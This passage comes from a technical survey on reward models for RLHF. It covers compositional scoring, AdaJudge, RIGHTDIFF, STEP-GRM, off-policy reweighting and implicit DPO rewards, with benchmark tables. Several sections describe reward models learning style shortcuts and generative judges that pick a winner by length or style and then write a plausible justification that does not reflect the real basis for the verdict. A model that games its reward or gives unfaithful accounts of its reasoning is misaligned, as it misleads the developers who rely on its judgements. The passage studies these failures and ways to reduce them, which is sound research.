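| Both wrong | 5% | 39% | 5% |

The weighted sum gets the preference between right answers backwards and greatly underestimates how much people dislike a confident wrong answer. More labelled pairs of the same kind would not help. The last column adds a feature that equals 1 only when an answer is both confident and wrong. Weights of +1 on confidence and −4 on the new feature then fit both rows. But the developer has to think of this feature and have labelled pairs to learn its weight from, and 13 features can be combined two at a time in 78 ways.

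The ratings may already include some interactions between features. "Helpfulness" had the largest weight in the GPT-3.5 version, and a language model might well rate a confident wrong answer as particularly unhelpful. Knowledge of that interaction would then come from the language model's training. The developer would also lose some of the transparency that makes a weighted sum attractive, because a helpfulness rating is itself a broad judgement whose reasons are hidden.

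### Letting one feature depend on another

A rubric that adds up marks for accuracy, clarity and tone has the same limitation as any weighted sum. It can overcome this only if the weight of one criterion depends on something else, such as the prompt or another criterion.

AdaJudge lets a reward model learn such dependence. It calculates one score from the response's last token, another from the average of all its tokens, and a third from a weighted average. A small network then weights each score based on the prompt and response. In principle, the model could base its judgement mostly on the conclusion of a mathematical solution, but on the whole text of a conversation.

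Miao and colleagues trained it on about 40,500 human preference pairs and compared it with simpler ways of producing the score. The table shows RM-Bench accuracy for two of the three base models.

| Base model | How it produces a score | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | AdaJudge | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 |
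| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 93.1 | 73.9 | 34.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Average of tokens | 86.0 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |

On Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge raised average accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered accuracy on hard comparisons by 13.6 points, to far below chance. The extra flexibility apparently helped the model learn to reward style. A model that can represent a condition still needs evidence about which condition to learn. On Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 8.2 points, but simply averaging the tokens raised it by 8.8.

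A developer can also state in words when a feature should count. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model to compare two responses in four stages. The model lists the differences between them and labels each one material or immaterial, turns the material differences into a rubric for that pair, judges both responses on each criterion, and then picks a winner. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt specifically asks for them, so bullet points can help a response when the user requested a list but otherwise make no difference.

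This rule specifies an interaction between prompt and style that the preference data might not contain. The seriousness of each fault also counts in the final stage, so a response with one serious error can lose even if it wins on most criteria.

A written rule helps only with the conditions it mentions. Suppose RIGHTDIFF has to compare a hedged wrong answer with a confident wrong one. If it treats confidence as style, it will ignore the difference, although people prefer the hedged answer 95% of the time. If it classes unjustified confidence as a material fault, it could write a criterion that covers this fault. Pretraining may well make the second outcome more likely, but the experiments did not test this case.

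### What written reasoning adds, and where it fails

An ordinary reward model has to judge correctness, tone and their combined effect in a single pass. A generative reward model can first write that an answer is wrong, then use that conclusion when it judges the answer's confidence. Writing the conclusion first should make it easier to apply conditions the model has already learned. This may partly explain why style had relatively little effect on some of the generative models in the earlier RM-Bench table, and why generative critics predicted success from partial answers more accurately than single-pass critics.

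But the written reasons may have little influence on the verdict. If training rewards a model only for choosing the correct winner, the model can choose by length or style and then write a plausible justification. Chen and colleagues designed RIGHTDIFF's training to discourage this.

The researchers first had a much larger language model write example comparisons, without telling it which response people had preferred. For the rubric, they gave it the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses, so it couldn't easily tailor the criteria to favour one of them. They discarded examples whose verdict differed from the human label.

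After training on these examples, the reward model went through reinforcement learning. It earned no reward for a wrong verdict, and its reward for a right one depended on how well its stated differences and criteria matched those in the reference example. Each statement could match only one reference item, so a vague remark couldn't earn credit several times. The method also limited how many statements could earn credit. Without this limit, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair, compared with 3.3 under the full method.

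The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts that lacked supporting evidence from the reference.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right without supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example comparisons only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict alone | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then rewarded for verdict and evidence | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

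Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, as one would expect if the model had learned shortcuts based on style. The fall to 5.1% in the last column is less surprising, because the full method trained the model to match reference evidence.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second paper led by the same researcher, checks the intermediate judgements more directly. Its model, STEP-GRM, writes a rubric, decides which response wins or whether they tie on each criterion, and then gives a final verdict. During training, a separate model called a probe judges the responses on one criterion at a time. The probe sees neither the rest of the rubric nor the final verdict, so it can't adjust its judgement to fit that verdict. Training rewards STEP-GRM for agreeing with the probe as well as for choosing the right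 winner. It also learns from high-quality rubrics that it sees only during training.

The researchers compared its judgements with reference evaluations that a language model had compiled from human feedback.

| Training | Final verdict correct | Individual criteria correct |
|---|---|---|
| Example comparisons only | 72.75% | 58.62% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict (and not the criteria) | 74.93% | 54.28% |
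| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 65.75% |

Training on the verdict alone improved the verdicts but made the judgements on individual criteria, which are supposed to support them, less accurate. A developer who reads such a rubric to learn why a response won could be misled. With only the probe's reward removed, accuracy on individual criteria was 56.45%, so most of the improvement depended on the probe.

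However, training on the verdict alone raised RM-Bench accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% in STEP-GRM's experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model. The full method reached 74.0%.

STEP-GRM's main weakness on new combinations is the last step. The probe can establish that two answers are equally wrong and that one is more confident, but it judges each criterion separately and can't check how the criteria should be combined. STEP-GRM learns how to combine them from the final preference labels. If those labels include no confident wrong answers, it could judge every criterion correctly and still choose the wrong response.

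Both methods produced useful rewards for policy training. The researchers used them to label response pairs, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy without reinforcement learning. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, rose from 51.3% to 56.4% with RIGHTDIFF and 56.6% with STEP-GRM. Labels from a Skywork reward model raised it to 55.1%, so most of the gain didn't require written comparisons. In the earlier story-writing experiments, reward models that reasoned first were also more accurate on a fixed test but usually produced policies with lower peak performance.

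The claim that RIGHTDIFF surpasses all open-source reward models needs qualification because the comparison omits Skywork V2. RIGHTDIFF and STEP-GRM average 76.1% and 75.7% on RM-Bench, while a Skywork V2 model also built on Qwen3-8B averages 82.6%. The models were trained on different data, so the gap doesn't show that written comparisons are worse. The main results divide RM-Bench by subject, so they don't show how often either method preferred a polished wrong answer to a plain right one.

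### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can match people's preferences everywhere. Such a model can be wrong for a new policy even after training on unlimited preference data.

The weighted sum in the previous example is misspecified because it can't represent the interaction between confidence and correctness. Suppose the old policy usually knows the answer, so that 90% of its pairs contain two right answers and 10% contain two wrong ones. People then choose the confident answer about 66% of the time (0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 5%), so the best weight on confidence is +0.68. Unlimited old data would only make the estimate of this weight more precise.

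Now suppose the policy changes so that half of its pairs contain two wrong answers. The best single weight for confidence is again −0.45, but the old reward model still adds 0.68 for it.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this argument for reward models in general. The parameters that minimise the loss on the old policy's responses can't do better on the new policy's responses than the parameters chosen for them, and usually do worse. The proposed remedy keeps the old labels but gives each pair the weight

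(new policy's probability of writing both responses) / (old policy's probability of writing both responses)

In the example, each pair of wrong answers gets a weight of 5, which raises their share of the total from 10% to 50%. Each pair of right answers gets a weight of about 0.56, which lowers their share from 90% to 50%. Retraining on the weighted pairs changes the learned weight on confidence from +0.68 to −0.45.

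This is the best compromise for the new policy, but the reward model now gets the preference between right answers backwards. Reweighting can't add an interaction the model can't represent. Like the reweighting method in the previous section, it can't help with a combination missing from the data.

The method improved policies in experiments where a gold reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. On a summarisation task, it raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with standard PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model on this task, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. On a chatbot task, a Qwen policy improved from 66.1% to 69.5% in a single run.

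Much of this improvement may instead come from the KL penalty, which the method also changes at each stage to measure distance from the latest policy rather than the original one. In a single-run comparison, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the KL change won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%, so the KL change accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. A weaker KL penalty throughout training also helped, but did not match the full method.

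The reweighting was extremely mild. Large weights make training unstable, so the researchers raised the probability ratios to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into a weight of about 1.014. The experiments are therefore only limited evidence for the strong correction described in the theory.

New human labels can supply the missing comparisons if the reward model is flexible enough to learn the interaction. New responses without human labels aren't enough. The same paper tested a method that samples responses from the current policy and adds synthetic labels. This method's average win rate on the summarisation task was 57.1%, below standard PPO's 62.9%, though its results varied widely between runs.

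Another limit of relabelling is that it covers a combination only after the policy has begun to produce it. Developers can avoid this limit by writing counterfactual training pairs in advance.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without first fitting a separate reward model. The resulting policy still implies a reward for every response:

implicit reward = β × log(trained policy's probability / reference policy's probability)

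If DPO has made one response more probable and another less probable, the first gets the higher implicit reward. Developers can use these rewards to label new pairs and continue training.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, 2024) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones trained on the same preference data. The two kinds were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90%. Across five settings with a distribution shift, the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

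Two of those settings isolated part of the shift. In one, the prompts came from the familiar dataset but a different language model wrote the responses. In the other, reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts had to judge summaries of news articles. The implicit model did worse in both, but neither test withheld a particular combination of features.

This may be because generating a good response is harder than recognising one. An implicit reward model has to represent every preference through the probabilities it assigns to whole responses, while an explicit model only has to produce a score.

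The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy for two rounds on new pairs labelled by either an explicit or an implicit reward model. The policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 reached 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

More recent policy results are mixed. In the 2025 off-policy experiments on summarisation, DPO had a lower win rate than standard reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model for a 1-billion-parameter policy (43.7% against 62.9%), but a higher one for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy (70.3% against 64.9%). DPO also did better when there were few labelled pairs. The win rates compare finished policies, so they don't show whether the gap in reward accuracy has narrowed.

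### Costs and comparison

The text-generation loss adds a little computation during training and needs no extra model or data. Compositional scoring takes much more computation to use, because giving each of 256 responses 13 ratings requires 3,328 ratings per prompt. Go and colleagues limited their tests with GPT-3.5 to 16 responses because of the computation required.

Written comparisons also take a lot of computation when there are many responses. An ordinary reward model can choose the best of 16 with 16 short passes. RIGHTDIFF compares two responses at a time, so a knockout tournament would take 15 comparisons, each of which could be thousands of tokens long. RIGHTDIFF was trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens per comparison, and STEP-GRM with a limit of 2,048. STEP-GRM's probe and reference rubrics add computation during training but not during use.

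Reweighting needs no new labels, but the developer has to retrain the reward model at each stage and know how probable every old response was under the policy that wrote it. Public datasets that mix responses from many models often lack those probabilities. Collecting new human labels avoids the need for them but adds annotation costs in every round.

The table compares how each method could help when the preference data lacks a combination. RM-Bench recombines style and correctness, but the studies that used it did not establish which combinations were absent from training.

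| Method | Possible source of the missing information | Kind of test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-generation loss | Pretraining | General shift | Slightly more training |
| Prompt-free and prompt-related reward | None beyond existing pairs and pretraining | General shift | Changes to training, but no extra model |
| Weighted sum of rated features | The rating model's own knowledge | General performance and overoptimisation | Many ratings per response |
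| AdaJudge | None beyond existing pairs and pretraining | Style and correctness recombined | A small extra network |
| RIGHTDIFF and STEP-GRM | Pretraining, example comparisons and written rules | Style and correctness recombined | Long written comparisons |
| Reweighting old pairs | None | Change in the policy | Repeated retraining and old probabilities |
| New human labels | The annotators | Change in the policy | Annotation and repeated retraining |
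| Explicit instead of implicit reward model | None beyond existing pairs and pretraining | General shift | A separate reward model |
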